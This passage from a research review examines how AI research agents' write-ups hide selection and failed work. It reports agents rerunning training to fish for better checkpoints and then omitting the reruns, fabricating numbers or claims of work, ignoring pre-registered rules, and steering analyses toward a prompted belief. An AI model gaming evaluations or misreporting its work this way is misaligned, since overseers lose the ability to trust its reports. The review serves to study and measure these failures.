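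On two of the three benchmarks, the log also contained the real result of each experiment. These were the nanoGPT speedrun, in which agents try to train a small language model faster than the current record, and Chip-Bench, in which they optimise a hardware design. The table covers 310 experiments from the speedrun and 150 from Chip-Bench.

| Share of experiments | Agent saw an improvement | Agent saw none | Agent gave no verdict |
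|---|---|---|---|
| Speedrun: really beat the run's best so far | 16% | 1% | 3% |
| Chip-Bench: really beat the run's best so far | 29% | 20% | 31% |
| Speedrun: a later experiment built on it | 91% | 20% | 33% |
| Chip-Bench: a later experiment built on it | 52% | 60% | 51% |

Only 16% of the results that agents called improvements on the speedrun were real improvements, and 29% on Chip-Bench. The Chip-Bench verdicts were close to worthless, because a result the agent called an improvement was no more likely to be one than a result it said nothing about. The speedrun verdicts were somewhat informative, mostly because the agents were nearly always right when they called a result a failure. They often mistook noise for success, because rerunning the same configuration changed the score by more than most of their modifications did.

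This standard is strict, because an agent would count as wrong for calling a result better than its starting point if an earlier run had done better still. But on the speedrun, the agents built on 91% of the supposed improvements, and 194 of the 324 follow-up experiments (60%) extended an improvement that wasn't real.

Omissions in the agent's notes affect the summary even if the agent writes it carefully. Suppose the agent in the invented project had written "improvement" after seven of its twelve runs on the kept branch, when only one or two of the gains were larger than the noise. A summary based on those notes would describe steady progress. The notes would support every statement in it, but the summary would omit the size of the noise, and the notes might not record it either.

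Agents never give a verdict on many of their results. On the benchmark where agents improve a language model, only 37% of 6,115 experiments ended in a verdict that the agent didn't later withdraw, and on Chip-Bench the share was 24%. These shares may be somewhat too low, because some models' logs omit their reasoning and an agent could draw a conclusion without writing it down. Still, if the agent never comments on a result, the stage that writes the summary has to go back to the raw output to find it.

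There is some evidence that agents evaluate results without checking the raw logs. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to produce a machine-learning paper with a chain of agents. The agents repeatedly reported success despite obvious failures. Trehan and Chopra traced this to the agent that evaluated the results, which read report files written during the experiments instead of the raw logs. In one project, training hit a time limit after 1% of the planned steps. The agent then replaced the planning method that was the point of the project with a simpler, standard one. It described the change as more efficient and in line with cutting-edge research, so an evaluator that read only this description would take the change for an improvement.

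These observations come from four projects with 2025 models, and Trehan and Chopra didn't count how often each failure occurred. The observations show that the mechanism exists but give little indication of how common it is.

### When software shortens the agent's memory

A language model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, so the software around the agent compacts its older working text into a shorter version. According to *Slipstream* (2026), compaction is now routine in long tasks, and systems often do it well before they reach the limit. An agent on a six-day project may write its final summary from text that has already been compacted twice.

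In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often an agent could still finish a task after a model had shortened the history of its work. They took 200 search, programming and office tasks that the agent had solved three times out of three. They stopped one successful run of each task partway through, had a model shorten the history to about 10% of its length, and let the same agent continue from there. The agent could use only as many further actions as the original run had needed. Across twelve models used for the shortening, the agent finished 56.7% of the tasks on average, ranging from 46.0% with the worst model to 68.5% with the best, Claude Opus 5.

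The fall from 100% to 56.7% probably overstates the damage. Choosing tasks that the agent completed three times out of three favours lucky runs, and some of those tasks would have failed on a fourth try even with the history intact. The limit on actions also penalises an agent that takes a slightly longer route. But neither problem can explain the gap of more than 20 points between the best and worst models, because the tasks, the agent and the limit were the same for all of them and only the shortened text differed.

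Whether information survived depended on where the agent had stored it. In programming tasks, the agent's changes were saved in files. An agent left with only those files three quarters of the way through still finished 71.9% of the tasks, and compacted notes raised this to 86.1%. In search tasks, most of what the agent had learned existed only in the working text. The agent did worse the later compaction came, scoring 52.9% when it came a quarter of the way through and 34.6% when it came at three quarters. Chen and colleagues list prior decisions and rejected alternatives among the things that the compacted text must include because files don't preserve them.

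This suggests that when agents do research, scores will usually survive because they are in files, but the reasons for abandoning a branch may be lost. That is an inference, since none of the tasks involved writing up research. Trehan and Chopra did observe something similar. As their projects went on, the agents lost track of earlier decisions and finished work. When writing up, the agent relied on recent files and didn't consult the original idea and hypotheses. If that happened in the invented project, the agent could report F1 as the metric after losing track of having started with accuracy, and the reader would be as misled as if the agent had hidden the switch.

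Compaction can also make tentative evidence look settled. Chen and colleagues often found this in failed runs, and more often when the agent stopped too early (56.7%) than when it used up its actions (46.0%). Min and Chen (2026) offer an explanation in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*. They collected 29 sets of compaction instructions from widely used agent systems, and in 21 of them the developers tell the model to record decisions or next steps as well as what happened. The model has to infer some of these decisions and steps. When Min and Chen checked 26,881 entries from one such system, they could find no source for up to 67.7% of the open to-do items, compared with at most 3.4% of the exact identifiers. The agent can't tell afterwards which entries record what happened and which ones the compacting model added.

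Min and Chen also traced 35 failed runs back to the action that caused the failure. In 29 of them, the agent was carrying out an entry in the compacted text, and 25 of those entries either had no support in earlier outputs or contradicted them. This evidence is observational, but when they automatically deleted unsupported entries before the agent could read them, the share of tasks it solved in all three attempts rose by 2.1% to 8.9%, so the entries caused some of the failures. The tasks involved phone apps and office documents. An equivalent in research would be a summary that changes "version 7 may be slightly better" to "version 7 is better; continue from there", which would add to the false improvements that agents already produce by misreading noise.

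### Reports from subagents

When a coordinating agent delegates experiments, it usually gets back a short report rather than the subagent's full working text. A subagent that tried nine settings and found one that worked can report only that one, and the coordinator then can't disclose the other eight because the report left them out. This argument is fairly convincing, but the closest experiments are on other kinds of text.

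In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) wrote a 195-word news article containing 26 marked facts and passed it through a chain of 100 language model steps. At each step, the model received the previous text and an instruction to share the important parts with the next AI agent. They ran 100 such chains. On average, 8.8 facts survived, and most of the losses came in the first 20 steps. Names and places tended to last, while hedges and details of evidence disappeared quickly. People who read texts from the end of these chains found them more credible and polished than the originals but remembered fewer facts from them.

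A research project might have two or three handoffs instead of 100, so we can't infer much about research agents from the total loss. The order in which things disappeared seems more relevant. Details of evidence disappeared first, and in a report on an experiment, those include "on one seed" and "after eight other settings failed."

A handoff can also mention a requirement without making clear that it is binding. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), one agent correctly noticed that an action needed an approval nobody had given. A second model wrote a handoff, and a third agent decided what to do. When the handoff stated the requirement directly, the third agent never took the forbidden action. After several rounds of compression, which the researchers simulated within a single response, 97.2% of the handoffs no longer presented the approval as a requirement,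 and the third agent took the action in 31.9% of cases. These handoffs often still mentioned the approval, but only as something to bear in mind. Putting the full requirement back into a set of weakened handoffs cut the rate of forbidden actions from 85.2% to zero.

The scenarios were about office approvals, so they are an analogy for research. In a research setting, a subagent might report that the comparison is invalid until someone reruns the baseline, and the coordinator might summarize this as "the baseline could be rerun in future work".

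There is also evidence that stronger models omit less when passing on information. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), coordinating agents had to build software with subagents and tell them the name of a required field. Agents using Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each had the name but failed to pass it on in 4 of 18 builds. This never happened with the stronger Claude Opus 5 or Kimi K3. However, the test covered instructions sent to subagents rather than results reported back, and a required field is an easy case because everyone agrees that it matters. Deciding whether a failed run matters enough to report takes judgement, and stronger models may not improve at that by the same amount.

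### Writing the text

Even an agent with a complete record can lose information when it turns that record into prose. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) tests for "smoothing" in reports in which seven systems summarised published research. A conclusion is smoothed when it has some support in the cited documents but is stronger or broader than the documents as a whole justify. For each conclusion, one model searched the cited documents for supporting evidence and another for evidence that contradicted or limited it. A third then scored the conclusion from 1 (well calibrated) to 5.

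In one report, a system concluded that a newer approach to generating images looked more promising than the established one. One of the cited papers found that people preferred the newer model's images, but it also included a table in which that model scored lower than the established one on a standard test. The system's conclusion didn't reflect the lower score.

For most systems, more than half of the conclusions scored 3 or higher, which the researchers consider materially misleading. Gemini Deep Research had the highest share, at 85% to 93% depending on the question set. Two systems using versions of GPT-5.6 had the lowest, at 23% to 32%. One of these two opened only 19% of the pages it cited, similar to how the evaluating agent read report files and skipped the logs.

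These measurements of finished reports are observational and depend on a language model's judgement. They also concern summaries of other people's findings. An agent that summarises its own experiments might do better, because it has the complete data, or worse, because it has spent six days trying to make the method work. Trehan and Chopra saw the second pattern in drafts where their agents claimed "the first ever paper" on a subject or "seminal contributions" regardless of the results. The researchers had to tone these claims down by hand.

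### Learning from papers that succeeded

A popular explanation for this optimism is that models learned to write about research from published papers, and failed studies rarely get published. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) gives the most developed version of this argument. It starts with what Chauhan calls the null result gap, which is the share of published hypotheses reported as successful minus the share that hold up. In psychology, if papers report about 92% of their hypotheses as successful and about 36% of studies replicate, the gap is 56 percentage points. Chauhan's rough estimates for drug discovery and cancer biology are 60 and 35 points.

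An AI research agent could then widen the gap in three steps. A search for papers on a hypothesis mostly finds positive ones, because null results are scarcer and are often worded differently. A language model turns the search results into a confident account. An automated reviewer then favors accounts that sound fluent and new. Chauhan gives these steps multipliers of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2, which together amplify the original bias about 2.2 times. A more cautious set of multipliers amplifies it about 1.5 times.

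The paper's example is ego depletion, the idea that using self-control leaves people with less of it. An agent that found only the early studies would see a large and consistent literature and might propose new treatments based on it, without having hallucinated anything. An agent that also found the large 2016 replication, which gave little support to the effect, would have reason to hesitate.

The numbers are weak evidence because the multipliers are rounded guesses based on research about other things, including the finding by Franco and colleagues that social scientists often don't write up null results. Multiplying the psychology gap by 2.18 gives 1.22, which is impossible for a difference between two shares. Chauhan replies that the product is an index, not a probability, and says the multipliers are not measurements of any deployed AI scientist. The paper leaves tests that could supply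 such measurements to future work. One would give agents collections of papers with a known share of null results.

In a study that Chauhan cites, GPT-4o mini wrote 6,510 quality reports on 217 papers that were retracted or otherwise in doubt, and none of the reports mentioned the retractions or concerns. This supports the idea that models can miss corrections to the scientific record when they read papers, but it isn't evidence of how they write about their own failed runs.

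Chauhan's argument is mainly about which hypotheses an agent will believe. It explains omissions in a summary only if we also assume that the agent has learned from thousands of papers that a write-up contains a question, a method that works and some supporting experiments, and so leaves out whatever doesn't fit. Trehan and Chopra come close to saying this when they note that papers present polished final versions and that models have few records of failed attempts to learn from. But they also suggest that their agents are enthusiastic because developers train models on human feedback that rewards agreeable and helpful answers. An agent trained that way might write a cheerful summary even if it had learned from many records of failed attempts.

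Both explanations predict the same drafts, so we can't use the drafts to decide between them. A direct test would be to train two models that differ only in whether their training data includes many accounts of failed research, then give both the same log to summarise. Only one of Trehan and Chopra's four projects ended in a paper. It reported that a method for detecting attempts to get around a model's safety training doesn't work well, and a conference for AI-written papers accepted it. This makes the simple version of the story harder to believe, because it shows that agents, with some human editing, can write up a failure when the failure is the main result. It doesn't show whether they also mention the failures on the way to a success.

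## How often do agents' write-ups hide selection and failed work?

To count omissions, researchers must compare an agent's write-up with the log of its work and decide which of the missing facts mattered. Few studies of AI agents do all of this. Most count related problems, such as false statements or missing files, so percentages from different studies often measure different things.

### Reruns that went unreported

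One of the clearest cases comes from InnovationEval, an evaluation by the research organisation Epoch AI. It tests whether an agent can discover a machine-learning technique as good as a recently published human one that it has never seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results. The technique to match was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a language model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Agents built on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each got 3,000 GPU-hours, a strong existing method to beat, and no internet access.

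Neither agent came close to SDPO. When they struggled to make progress, both began repeating almost identical training runs so that random variation would make a useless method look better. The transcripts show that both agents recognised this would falsely inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of a model from points in its training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some metrics, and Sol's didn't mention them at all.

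Fable 5's improvement disappeared once Owen and Bye discounted the reruns. Sol's method did have a small real effect. On a generous assessment, it achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it also made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores at similar training times and counted only the part of the method that was within the scope of the task, the figure fell to 15%. The lower figure reflects two corrections at once, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from removing the selection.

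The agents also barely acknowledged existing work in their write-ups, even where their own reasoning showed that they had built on it. They described their methods in detail, although the new parts had little effect. Owen and Bye comment that the write-ups weren't directly untrue.

GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, did something similar. It achieved the highest score in the evaluation with a method derived from a partial reimplementation of SDPO, whose paper was probably in its training data. It never mentioned SDPO or said that its method was based on earlier work, though it had searched the starting code for the word "SDPO". This omission wouldn't mislead an engineer who only wants to know whether the method works, but the evaluation was meant to find out whether AI can make discoveries, and it would badly mislead anyone asking that question.

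Owen and Bye leave open whether the agents were cheating, confused or incoherent. The transcripts are good evidence that the agents understood the effect of the reruns when they launched them. They are weaker evidence that the agents decided to hide the reruns, because an agent may have lost track of its earlier reasoning by the time it writes its report. Fable 5 evidently hadn't lost track completely, since it mentioned some of the reruns.

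These findings are more trustworthy than most in this area because people read the transcripts and checked the results. But the evaluation covers only a handful of agents on a single task, so we can't use it to estimate how common the behaviour is.

### 135 papers and their records

Lee and colleagues report much larger numbers. Their benchmark has 15 open problems from ten scientists, most of whom work or used to work at US national laboratories. Each scientist recommended one or more of their own papers, proposed an unpublished direction for a follow-up, and listed conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. One problem is to find how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output becomes useless. About half of the problems are exploratory in this way, so the scientist may specifically want to read about failures.

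The agents worked under generous conditions. They had the original paper, its code and data, internet access and no time limit. When an agent stopped, the researchers restarted it up to five times to review and improve its work. The average submission took about 14 hours. The researchers told the agents in advance how they would assess the work, including the rule that every number in the paper must trace to an entry in the log.

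Another agent, built on GPT-6 Astra, graded each submission four times against two lists of conditions, one on whether the work was trustworthy and one on whether it achieved what the scientist had asked for. None of the 135 submissions met every condition, and 114 failed the integrity check.

| What the judge found | Submissions out of 135 | Kind of problem |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers that contradict the recorded evidence | 85 | False statement |
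| Claims of work that the agent never did | 68 | False statement |
| Inadequate files or records | 128 | Gap in the record, which may conceal an omission |

The first two rows add up to 153, but only 114 submissions failed the integrity check, so at least 39 had both problems.

Neither of the first two rows counts omissions. An agent that reports only the best of twenty seeds, copies the score correctly and keeps every log has made no false claim and has not contradicted its evidence. The third row is more relevant, because without a record of attempted work nobody can tell whether the paper left something out.

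Only seven submissions had adequate records, so at least 14 of the 21 that passed the integrity check lacked them. For those papers, a pass means only that the judge found no breach in whatever the agent had kept. Any count of omissions based on logs has this problem, because an agent that keeps poor records gives the judge less to find. Lee and colleagues partly deal with it by making the records one of the requirements.

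They also searched the agents' logs for causes of failure. The agents' recurring weaknesses included checking their own work too leniently, being too reluctant to go back and try something else, and reducing the task without being asked. Reducing the task can easily lead to omission. If the scientist asks for tests on ten materials and the agent decides to test only three, the paper may describe those three tests accurately without mentioning that ten were requested.

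GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 submissions, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 of 15, and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4 of 15. The other six agents, which included Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3, failed it on all 90 of theirs. Chance could explain the gap between 11 and 6, but not the gap between the top three agents and the rest.

The results show some sign of progress between versions of the same model. Claude Opus 5.5 passed four times, while Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 were among the six models that never passed. If the four passes had fallen at random among these three models' 45 submissions, the chance of all four belonging to Opus 5.5 would be less than 1%. However, many such comparisons are possible, and this one looks interesting partly because of its result.

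An agent can also pass this check without disclosing everything. The two models with the most passes are the same two that left out the reruns and the reliance on SDPO in InnovationEval. The tasks were different, and Lee and colleagues had spelled out their rules on conduct, which may have helped. But the results are consistent with the two evaluations measuring different things, since an agent can get better at making only supported claims without getting better at mentioning what would weaken them.

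One reason to be careful with the pass rates is that GPT-6 Astra graded its own submissions and had the highest pass rate. It may well deserve that result, but a model's own way of documenting work could also be easier for it to follow, or it could miss its own mistakes when grading.

The other is that a submission must meet every condition to pass, which magnifies small errors by the judge. Suppose the list has 30 conditions and the judge wrongly fails 2% of those that a paper meets. If these errors are independent, 45% of perfect papers will fail (1 − 0.98^30). Grading each paper four times reduces random errors, but not mistakes that the judge makes every time.

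The count of 11 passes for Astra would be too high if the grading favoured it, and the total of 21 would be too low if the grading was too strict. Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked individual claims by hand, which avoids both the all-or-nothing rule and the reliance on one model's verdict.

### How well an AI judge finds these failures

People can't read hundreds of logs that each contain days of work, so almost every large study relies on an AI judge. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* gives figures on how well such judges work.

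The researchers turned published papers into 100 tasks. For each task, the agent receives a description of the state of the field and an unresolved problem, but not the paper's method or answer. Thirty tasks have a score to beat, and the other 70 are open-ended. Eight agents each attempted all the tasks, producing 800 projects that averaged 92 steps. Every project ended with the agent reviewing its own report.

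Three experts read full project records, including code, data and execution logs, and developed a list of 45 kinds of failure. Some of these aren't visible in the report. For example, an agent may claim a result that its code doesn't produce or describe a method that it never ran. The experts then labelled 50 projects, and the researchers compared two AI judges with the experts. One judge was an agent that could open all the files, run code and follow a detailed set of rules. The other was a single call to Claude Opus 5, which saw only the transcript.

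| | Agent with access to all files | Single call with the transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the experts' findings that the judge also made | 80.7% | 63.5% |
| Share of the judge's findings that the experts shared | 85.4% | 70.2% |
| Agreement beyond chance (1 is perfect) | 0.75 | 0.53 |

The experts' agreement with each other, on the same scale as the last row, was 0.85 after five rounds of discussion and refinement, and the better judge came close to that. The researchers conclude that a judge needs access to the files. That seems right for failures that the transcript doesn't reveal, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of file access, because the better judge also had more steps and more detailed rules.

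For every 100 failures that the experts find, the better judge finds about 81 and adds 14 that the experts don't accept. Its total of about 95 is close to the experts' total, even though many of the individual verdicts differ. A judge like this can give a reasonable estimate of how common failures are across hundreds of projects, but it is too unreliable to decide whether a particular report is misleading.

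We can also estimate how many failures the experts found. The better judge disagreed with the experts 33 times for every 100 failures on the experts' list, and on 7.9% of all verdicts. If the researchers pooled all their verdicts to calculate these figures, the experts found each kind of failure in about 24% of projects on average (7.9/33), or 11 different kinds per project. The weaker judge's figures give almost the same number.

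With so many failures, probably close to 100% of projects have at least one, so that share would be of little use. We would want a separate figure for each kind of failure, such as concealed negative results. The judge adds one label for each instance it detects, and a project can have many labels, so the share of labels that concern concealed results is different from the share of projects with a concealed result. The researchers also report the 30 tasks with a target separately from the 70 without, because the two groups cover different fields and kinds of contribution.

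The overall level of agreement may not hold for omissions. Agreement was higher for failures that leave concrete evidence, such as code that contradicts the report, than for those that require judgement about the agent's thinking. An omitted run is partly both, because the judge can confirm from the files that the run happened and that the report doesn't mention it, but must then decide whether a reader would have wanted to know. A judge trained on the same published papers as the agent might well treat the same things as not worth mentioning.

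All eight agents showed the same failures, so the researchers attribute them to the models rather than the software around them. The design gives only limited support for this conclusion because each model ran in only one piece of software, and six of the eight ran in the same one, Claude Code. The study therefore can't separate the effects of the model from those of the software. The tested models, such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5 mini, are also no longer the strongest available.

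### Two abstracts and the plans behind them

The drug-trial studies in the second section could count omissions because the researchers had a plan to compare with each publication. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* allows the same comparison for an AI agent. An agent built on GPT-6.1 Sol carried out five projects using public data and recorded its plans before running the experiments. Its instructions were to submit negative results and failures as they were. A second agent, built on Claude Opus 5.5, received the draft and the records, reran the analysis, and checked whether the conclusions followed from the evidence.

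In a project on training a program to find small patches of wetland, the agent compared satellite embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes to describe each place, with ordinary seasonal satellite images. It had four estimates of the benefit, based on different splits of the data. Its draft abstract began with the largest estimate and omitted planned conditions that had given different results.

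If the four estimates were independent and differed only by chance, the largest would on average be about one standard deviation too high. The real bias could be smaller because the splits came from the same data, or larger if the omitted conditions would have lowered the estimate further. A reader of the abstract couldn't estimate the bias or know that there might be one.

After the review, the agent added the missing conditions and rewrote the abstract. The final paper reports that the embeddings helped find more small wetlands in the split the agent had planned to use, but that the gain didn't transfer reliably. It also warns that its margins of error don't include the uncertainty from choosing a split.

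In the other project, the agent studied whether embeddings help match wetlands with similar water conditions when a program already has data on terrain, surface water and drainage. It had planned a good test of this, which was to shuffle the embeddings across locations and also repeat the analysis with other seeds. If shuffled embeddings changed the results as much as real ones, the apparent benefit couldn't be due to the information in them. Before seeing any results, the agent also wrote a rule for when it would have to qualify its claim.

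The shuffled embeddings and the other seeds did produce changes as large as those from the real embeddings. The draft's abstract still presented the benefit as a finding and didn't apply the rule. The reviewer classed this as critical, its only finding of that severity in all five projects. In the revised version, the agent kept the same numbers but drew nearly the opposite conclusion, reporting as its main result that "an increment attributable to the embeddings was not established".

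The reviewer reproduced the reported numbers in every project, including these two, and in the second the regenerated paper was byte-for-byte identical to the submitted one. The reviewer found the problems only because it had the plans and compared them with what each abstract emphasised.

It is unclear why the agent ignored its own rule. The rule and the controls were still in its files, but the software had compacted the agent's working text during that project, and the agent may not have reread the rule before writing. It corrected the abstract once the reviewer pointed out the problem. This is consistent with forgetting, but an agent that had deliberately favoured the better story might have done the same.

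In the other three projects, the reviewer's main criticisms were about design and interpretation. In one, the agent had used the same database as the ground truth and as the source of its audit labels. So selective reporting was the leading problem in two of the five drafts. With so few projects, the true rate for this agent could be anywhere from about 5% to 85%. The agent accepted 29 of the reviewer's 40 criticisms in full and the other 11 in part, but nobody reviewed the final versions. AI models made all the assessments.

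The researcher also changed the study's plan partway through. After three results were in, the researcher decided to count an earlier pilot project as one of the five and skipped the last planned run. After seeing one of two sets of external AI reviews, the researcher also decided which set to use as the main result. The paper discloses both changes and gives the scores from both sets. The reviewer that assessed both versions gave an average of 5.4 out of 10 each time, so readers can see that the choice of review set made little difference.

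### Why there is no single rate

There is therefore little direct evidence about omissions. In InnovationEval, two agents hid or played down their reruns, and two of the five drafts from the wetland projects left things out. Luo and colleagues found a few papers that didn't mention changes to the data. The two large studies cover nearly a thousand projects between them, but their headline results mix omissions with fabrication, poor records and bad reasoning, so the 114 failures out of 135 are not an estimate of how often agents hide unwelcome results.

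Any rate would also depend on how hard the tasks are, because an agent that succeeds on its first attempt has no failures to leave out. The agents in InnovationEval had little besides failures to report. If agents present half of their failed projects as successes, and 70 projects in 100 succeed, readers will see 85 reports of success, of which 15 (18%) will be wrong. If only 5 in 100 succeed and agents still misreport half of their failures, readers will see about 52 reports of success, of which 90% will be wrong.

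The manager in the invented project is somewhere between these two cases. To decide how much to trust a reported 1.9-point gain, the manager would need to know how often agents actually improve a defect detector that the company has already spent years tuning, and how often they make a failure look like a success.

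## Could a reader tell that an agent had searched for its conclusion?

The manager in the invented project might hope that a careful reading of the report would reveal the search, since a result that took a lot of searching might look forced. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) had agents try 100 analyses each and report one. The researchers logged every analysis, so they knew what each report left out.

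### Same data, opposite beliefs

Miao and colleagues chose four questions with conflicting published answers: whether immigration affects public support for the welfare state, whether coffee affects health, whether social media affects teenagers' mental health, and whether the ratio of two groups of gut bacteria affects body mass index. For each question they wrote two prompts stating opposite beliefs. In the immigration prompts, one scientist wanted tougher immigration laws and thought immigration undermines support for welfare, while the other wanted looser laws and thought immigration might strengthen it. Both prompts told the agent to analyse the data rigorously, and neither asked for a particular result.

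The researchers ran 20 agents per belief on each question, or 160 in all, using Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. In each of ten rounds, an agent fitted ten statistical models, varying choices such as the outcome, the countries and the control variables, and saw the results before planning the next round. It then picked one of its 100 models as its main finding.

Dozens of human research teams had already analysed the same immigration survey data, so their results can be compared with the agents'. Borjas and Breznau later found, in *Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings* (2026), that the teams' results tended to match their prior views. Among 42 teams with a clear view, the two sides differed by an average of 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points, in their estimates of how much support for welfare changes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one point. The opposed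 agents differed by 0.020, about 72% of the human gap. The comparison is a little loose because Miao and colleagues sorted the human teams by whether they expected immigration to reduce support for welfare, while the agents' prompts also gave them political views.

The researchers then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and survey years, which destroyed any real link with attitudes to welfare. The opposed agents still differed by 0.008, a gap that can only have come from their choices. Opposed agents also diverged on the other three questions. On immigration, they still diverged when the researchers switched to Codex with GPT-5.4, and when the researchers specified in advance exactly which quantity to estimate.

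The agents' conflicting results would also have looked more convincing to a reader than the human teams' conflicting results. A z-score is an estimate divided by its standard error, and a score above about 2 or below about -2 counts as statistically significant. The average z-scores of the two groups of agents were 5.7 apart, compared with 0.6 for the human teams.

These prompts pushed the agent harder than a bare statement of belief would. They told it to trust its own judgment about which findings were most credible, and reminded it to recall its perspective at the start of every round. The task also forced each agent to choose one result from 100. The experiment is therefore good evidence of what a search can do to a report, but weaker evidence of how often an ordinary request leads to such a search.

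### Exploring and selecting

In the first round, agents with opposite beliefs got nearly identical results. The gap widened over the next nine rounds. Since the beliefs were in the prompt from the start, the agents apparently needed some results to react to before their beliefs made much difference.

Two agents, for example, fitted simple models in which more immigration went with slightly less support for welfare. In its notes, the agent with the anti-immigration prompt recorded this as a consistent negative effect. The other wrote that differences between countries probably distorted the estimate, and planned to adjust for them. The belief in each agent's prompt determined whether it questioned the result, though a competent analyst could have responded either way.

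The agents also favoured measures that tended to support their position. Analyses based on the number of immigrants already living in a country mostly gave negative results, while those based on yearly flows more often gave positive ones. The odds of using flows were 2.2 times as high for pro-immigration agents as for anti-immigration agents.

Miao and colleagues count the growth of the gap between rounds one and ten as exploration. They count any further increase, from the average model in round ten to the model the agent reported, as selection. Both contributed substantially on all four questions, so asking an agent to report its average result instead of the one it chose would remove only part of the gap. The line between them is partly a convention, because an agent that sees a flattering result and spends the next round on variations of it is already selecting, though this definition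 counts it as exploring.

### What the reviewers could see

Before review, one agent checked each final analysis and repaired its statistics where necessary. A reviewer built on GPT-5.4 then judged whether the analysis had an error serious enough to make its estimate untrustworthy. The gaps above include only the 137 of 160 analyses (86%) that passed. People with PhD-level training in statistics also judged 40 of the analyses, three to each, without knowing that an AI had produced them. In 31 of the 40 cases (78%), at least two of the three passed the analysis.

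The reviewers didn't agree much about which analyses were bad. The AI reviewer matched the human majority on 28 of the 40, or 70%. If it passed 86% of this sample, as it did of the full set, we would expect about 70% agreement by chance, given the two pass rates. So the review shows that most of the analyses look acceptable to most reviewers, but it doesn't reliably separate sound analyses from unsound ones. The review also didn't favour either side, since the researchers found no significant difference in pass rates between opposed beliefs on any question.

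A better reviewer would still have missed the search. One of the summaries describes a regression of support for government-provided jobs on the number of immigrants in 35 countries, using surveys from 2006 and 2016 and some standard controls. Suppose one agent had planned this analysis before opening the data, and another had picked it from 100 analyses because it gave the desired answer. Their summaries would be identical, so a reviewer who saw only the summary would have to judge them the same way, even though the second agent's p-value would be misleading for the reasons given earlier about forking paths.

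A reader can at most work out how many analyses the agent could have tried. The dataset has six questions about welfare, six measures of immigration and five survey years. An analyst can use the welfare questions separately or combine them, which gives seven options, and the survey years form 31 possible subsets. That makes 7 × 6 × 31 = 1,302 combinations before anyone chooses a control variable, though some would be hard to defend or lack data.

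A reader who knew the dataset well could also guess whether a given set of choices favours a positive or a negative result. Miao and colleagues trained a program to predict the sign of a result from only a description of the analysis. Given one analysis with a positive result and one with a negative result, it would rank them correctly about 92% of the time. That figure may be somewhat high, because the researchers split the analyses at random and each agent's models often resemble one another. A reader who knows that a measure favours positive results still doesn't know why the agent used it.

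### The m-value

Since readers can't recover the other 99 analyses from the report, Miao and colleagues propose generating a new set and checking where the reported result falls in it. Their m-value (short for "multiverse value") is the probability that a randomly drawn plausible analysis of the same data would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. A p-value, by contrast, is based on how results would vary with other data under the same analysis.

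If t is the reported result and T is the result of a randomly drawn plausible analysis, then

m = 2 × min{Pr(T ≤ t), Pr(T ≥ t)}.

The m-value formula doubles the smaller of the two tails, as a two-sided p-value does. If the reported analysis is a random draw from the plausible ones, its m-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. So 5% of reports that involved no selection will have an m-value below 0.05.

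The researchers estimate m with a procedure they call Agentic Bootstrap. A language model first writes several researcher personas with opposing beliefs, plus a neutral one. Multiple agents work under each persona and log every model they fit, including those they would never report. Other agents critique and revise the logged analyses, and a reviewer discards any with a major error. The remaining analyses form the reference set. Software then finds the share of the set at or above the reported result and the share at or below it, and doubles the smaller share.

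In the invented project, the agent reported that its defect detector beat the old method by 1.9 points on F1. Leads on F1 and accuracy aren't directly comparable, so the company divides each lead by its standard error. If the standard error is 1 point, the reported lead becomes a score of 1.9. Agents then produce 200 plausible evaluations of the same two methods on the same photographs, half using F1 and half using accuracy. Suppose 20 of the F1 evaluations score at least 1.9 and none of the accuracy ones do. The upper tail is 20/200 = 0.10, and doubling it gives m = 0.20. The reported lead is on the high side, but not unusual. The 24 combinations listed earlier would have been too few to show much, because even the highest of 24 results has an m-value of 2/24, or 0.083.

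For the immigration question, 60 agents produced about 6,000 analyses, of which 4,392 passed review. The whole reference set cost about $100. The middle 95% of its z-scores ran from −5.3 to 2.9, so an analyst could find a strongly significant negative effect, a significant positive one or no significant effect without making an error that the reviewer considered major. The corresponding range of effect sizes was 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single analysis. A reader who takes one confidence interval as the full uncertainty would be seriously overconfident about this question.

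The researchers then calculated m-values for 897 analyses that the 42 human teams had reported. If these had been random draws from the reference set, 5% would have had m below 0.05 and 1% below 0.01. The actual figures were 13.5% and 1.8%. Among statistically significant human results, 40% had m below 0.05, compared with 16.7% of the agents' significant results.

As Miao and colleagues say, this is consistent with substantial selective reporting. But the teams reported about 21 analyses each, so most of the 897 analyses were not a single result picked from many. The tests behind the finding also treat the 897 analyses as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The human results would fall in the tails just as often if people simply analyse such data differently from agents.

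### Who decides what is plausible?

An m-value depends on which analyses are in the reference set and how many of each kind it contains. In the defect example, suppose the agents prefer accuracy and use F1 in only 20 of their 200 evaluations. If a fifth of the F1 evaluations still reach 1.9, the upper tail is 4/200 and m falls from 0.20 to 0.04. The same claim now looks like an outlier only because the agents usually chose accuracy.

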